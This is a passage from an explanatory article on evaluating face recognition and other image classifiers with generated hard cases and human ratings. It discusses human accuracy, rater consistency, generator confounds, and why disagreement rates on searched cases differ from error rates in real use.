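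Mecke and colleagues state this premise openly. The main objection to it in face recognition is that people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) says the average person gets 60% to 90% of such comparisons right in laboratory tests, where guessing would give 50%. The photographs in these tests are generally good and appear side by side, often with no time limit. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites error rates of 10% to 20% under ideal conditions, even among people who compare faces for a living, and notes that the best AI systems beat most people on high-quality images.

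People may be even less accurate with children. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* cites an experiment in which participants made errors on more than 50% of comparisons of adults and more than 60% of comparisons of children. Guessing between "same" and "different" would be wrong only about half the time, so the task probably offered more than two answers. In the face study, the pairs that Dlib accepted and people rejected most clearly were mainly of children, so the study used human judgement as the standard where it may be least reliable. Dlib's own warning about children is better evidence of its weakness with them than the ratings are.

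People also differ widely in how well they recognise faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports results on a difficult test for students (82% correct), forensic examiners (90%) and super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability (97%). With only seven super-recognisers, their lead over the examiners could be due to chance. Zang and colleagues describe a study of 289 pairs of twins in which scores on a face memory test correlated at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between non-identical ones, a sign that the ability is partly inherited. They suggest that developers should perhaps compare algorithms with the best people instead of the average.

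However, people can reveal a model's errors without being more accurate than the model, as long as they make different mistakes. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, using 84 pairs of real photographs and 73 people, from students to forensic examiners. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random same-person pair is rated more likely to show the same person than a random different-person pair. The algorithm's AUC was 0.947, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement.

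The researchers put the algorithm's scores on the same scale as people's ratings and averaged the two for each pair. The combination generally beat the algorithm alone if the person's AUC was no more than 0.092 below the algorithm's:

0.947 − 0.092 = 0.855

Adding ratings from a person who scored below 0.855 usually made the result worse. When the researchers combined the algorithm only with people above that limit and used the algorithm alone otherwise, the average AUC was 0.969. So raters who are somewhat less accurate than a model can still correct some of its errors, but much weaker raters mostly add errors. The limit depends on the test and the algorithm, and fewer people may score above it with the more accurate algorithms of 2026.

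A panel does better than its average member. If each of ten raters had a 75% chance of being right about every pair, and their mistakes were independent, most of them would be right 92% of the time. In practice, some pairs mislead nearly everyone, and a search for hard cases is likely to find more of these pairs.

How far human judgement can serve as the standard for a model depends on what the system is for. Whether a passport belongs to a traveller, or whether a mark is a melanoma, is a matter of fact, and a model that gets it right is right even if most people disagree. Biopsies had settled the diagnosis for 13,072 of the 20,260 dermoscopic images that DeGrave and colleagues used. For a generated face, people's judgement is the only standard available, and for a phone it is arguably the right one. An owner can reasonably object that the phone would open for a face nobody would mistake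 for theirs, even if no living person has that face.

### Do the ratings capture what people expect?

A quick answer about two strangers on a screen may be a poor guide to what someone wants from their own phone, and it may change from day to day. Carragher and Hancock describe an experiment in which people took the same test of 200 pairs on three consecutive days. Participants got about 90% right each day, but only 75% to 80% of the pairs right on all three days. Many of their errors were on pairs they judged correctly on another day.

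In Carragher and Hancock's experiment, 113 people judged the same 80 pairs three times in one session. Averaging a person's three answers gave better results than any single round, and averaging the answers of three different people gave better results still. Repeating the task over three weeks instead of in one session brought no further benefit. A tester who can collect 30 ratings per pair would therefore do better to ask 30 people once than to ask ten people three times.

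Generated pairs can also make people unusually strict. A face and its slightly altered copy often have the same pose, lighting and background, so a small change to the nose stands out. In two ordinary photographs, people might attribute the same difference to the camera angle. If the raters in the face study were stricter for this reason, that would explain some of Dlib's apparent leniency.

A tester can check for this by mixing in real photographs of known people. If raters recognise 90% of the real same-person pairs but accept only half of the slightly altered faces as the same person, either the alterations changed the identity or the side-by-side comparison made them look larger than they were. Showing the altered face with a new background and pose would help to show which explanation is right.

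Groups of people can also use the same answer scale differently. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that examiners used all seven steps of a scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. An average rating near the middle can therefore come from cautious raters in one group and from confident raters who contradict each other in another.

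### Will the model meet such cases?

People may find an image easy to label even if it doesn't look like a real photograph. *Finetuning of GLIDE stable diffusion model for AI-based text-conditional image synthesis* reports a test in which a dermatologist viewed real and generated images of skin conditions. The dermatologist distinguished real from generated images with 96% accuracy, and named the right condition for 89% of the generated images but only 40% of the real ones. The generated images were apparently clearer examples of each condition than the real ones. The test had only one rater, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large.

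*When expertise fails* cites a review of medical image generators that found no standard way to test whether their images are biologically valid or only look plausible.

Searches make the problem worse because they tend to move away from typical images. Even without a search, Speth and colleagues' classifier made more errors farther from the centre of the latent space. When they set all the latent numbers to zero, which gives the most typical version of each sign, it got all 43 signs right, but its failure rate rose to 33% at the widest range they tried. The classifier may be weak on unusual signs, or the more distant images may no longer show signs properly. Le Coz and colleagues left out their most distant digits partly because image quality fell there. In the face study, too, the faces that best met Dlib's criteria lay farthest from the base.

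Rare cases still matter when someone can choose the input. A thief who wants to unlock a phone needs only one face that works, however rare such faces are. For ordinary use, a tester can encode real photographs into latent space and count how many land near a group of failures. If some do, similar cases are likely to come up in use. The count is only approximate, since the encoder may lose details that affect the model's output.

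### Did the generator or the search create the difference?

A step in latent space often changes several features at once. If a step that adds glasses also makes the face look ten years older, and the model then rejects it, the glasses may not be the reason. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the darker surrounding skin in their "malignant" images represented darker skin or dimmer lighting, because their generators mixed the two. Either cause would be serious. If it is skin tone, the developer needs more training images of dark skin. If it is lighting, patients with dark skin may still get worse results, because many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin accurately.

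Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, tried to measure such side effects and correct for them. They wanted to know whether three face recognition models were less accurate for some groups of people, and built their test as follows:

1. They generated random faces and moved each one through latent space to make six versions, a man and a woman who looked White, Black or East Asian.
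2. A person checked 1,000 such sets for realism and for the intended race and gender. Of the 300 sets that passed, an algorithm picked 100 with varied faces, which gave 600 faces.
3. They changed the pose, lighting, age or expression of each face, one at a time, which gave 10,200 images.
4. They formed 12,000 pairs that should show one person and 36,000 that should show two people of the same race and gender.
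5. Nine people judged each pair on a five-step scale from "likely same" to "likely different".

These judgements replaced the intended labels. For each pair, the researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. Ratings ran from 0 (same person) to 1 (different people), and a pair counted as the same person if the average was 0.3 or less.

Suppose researchers make a face look older, and the nine ratings are 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. The middle five average 0.5, so the pair counts as two people, although the researchers meant it to show one. A model that rejects the pair would be making an error only under the intended label.

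Other raters judged single images for age, expression, skin type, gender and how artificial they looked. Their answers showed whether an edit had worked as intended. The researchers also removed about 900 of the 48,000 pairs because a face looked too artificial.

Changes in pose and expression affected the three models more than changes in age and lighting. All three made the fewest errors on White faces, and one did markedly worse on Black women. People's judgements of the pairs did not differ between the groups, so the raters probably did not cause the gap. Faces made from the same starting point often had nearly identical hair, so people might have been matching hairstyles. Liang and colleagues removed the hair and found similar trends.

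The design does not search for pairs on which a particular model is weak. The researchers acknowledge that an edit can change features other than the intended one, and raters can reveal this only for the features they are asked about. The researchers did not know whether the raters came from different parts of the world, so the other-race effect may have influenced the ratings. They also did not compare the results with real photographs.

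### Why a disagreement rate is not an error rate

The share of searched cases on which a model disagrees with people does not show how often it will fail in use. That depends on how common each kind of case is:

error rate in use = sum, over all kinds of case, of (how often it occurs × how often the model fails on it)

A search measures how often a model fails on the selected cases, but not how often such cases occur. Suppose a phone accepts 99% of the lookalikes that a search finds, and one in a million other strangers. If one stranger in 10,000 resembles the owner that closely, the phone will accept about 100 strangers in a million. If only one in a million does, it will accept about two. The test result is 99% either way, but the phone's overall error rate differs by a factor of 50.

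Results for the same classifier also depend on how the tester searches. When Speth and colleagues halved the limit on how far their search could move each latent number, the traffic-sign classifier's failure rate fell from 76% to 49%. Doubling the original limit raised the rate to 91%. When the search started from the most typical version of each sign, where the classifier made no mistakes, it still produced a wrong answer for 28 of the 43 signs (65%).

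Even without a search for hard cases, a test can have the wrong mixture of cases. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* points out that people rarely present someone else's identity document. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor and a system accepts 2% of impostors, it lets through one impostor for every 50,000 travellers. A laboratory test in which half the pairs show two different people would have 500 times as many opportunities for that error.

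Searched cases can still help compare models. If two models judge the same images and neither was used in the search, the one that disagrees with people more often is probably worse on that kind of image. After a developer changes a model, a new search with the same settings can show whether failures have become harder to find. Rerunning only the old cases is a weaker test, because the developer may have fixed the model's errors on those images but not on similar ones.

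### Checks that separate the explanations

Four checks help to locate the cause of a disagreement. The table applies them to a model that seems to confuse children.

| Check | Result that points to the model | Result that points to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of the same kind | The model also confuses real children whose identities are known | It tells real children apart, so the generated faces may be unrealistic |
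| A second generator | Children again have the most false acceptances | The pattern disappears, so the first generator may have caused it |
| A random baseline | Unsearched pairs of children also fool the model more often than pairs of adults | Only searched pairs fool it, so the fault may matter only to an attacker |
| Expert raters | Specialists also see two children | Specialists see one child, so the first raters may have been wrong |

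Real photographs give the strongest evidence, because they have known answers and need no generator. To check the effect of pinkness, DeGrave and colleagues digitally shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs and recorded how each classifier's score changed. Making the photographs pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score by up to 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale and raised Scanoma's, as the generated images had suggested. DeGrave and colleagues could not run the same check on most other features, because they had no reliable way to add, say, an irregular pigment network to a photograph without changing anything else. For those features, a tester would have to collect photographs with and without the feature and match them as closely as possible in other respects.

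DeGrave and colleagues also retrained some of their generators from scratch, and the new versions changed the same features. An accident of training is therefore an unlikely explanation. The changes could still reflect a bias from the generator's design or training images, which were the same in both versions.

Guo and colleagues (2026) compared six networks using two generators and a random baseline. For 3D faces with turned heads, results from the random and searched sets did not conflict, but the networks' ranking changed with photorealistic faces. A tester with only one generator could have relied on the random baseline and still drawn a conclusion that held for only one kind of face.

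The random baseline in Speth et al. (2025) is less informative because nobody checked how many images in either group still showed a readable sign.

For faces, the experts could be forensic examiners or super-recognisers. Because they are scarce, a tester would show them only the pairs with the largest disagreements, mixed with real pairs of known identity to measure the experts' accuracy. Phillips and colleagues' results suggest that if a rater's AUC on the real pairs is far below the model's, that rater's disagreement with the model is weak evidence of a fault in the model.
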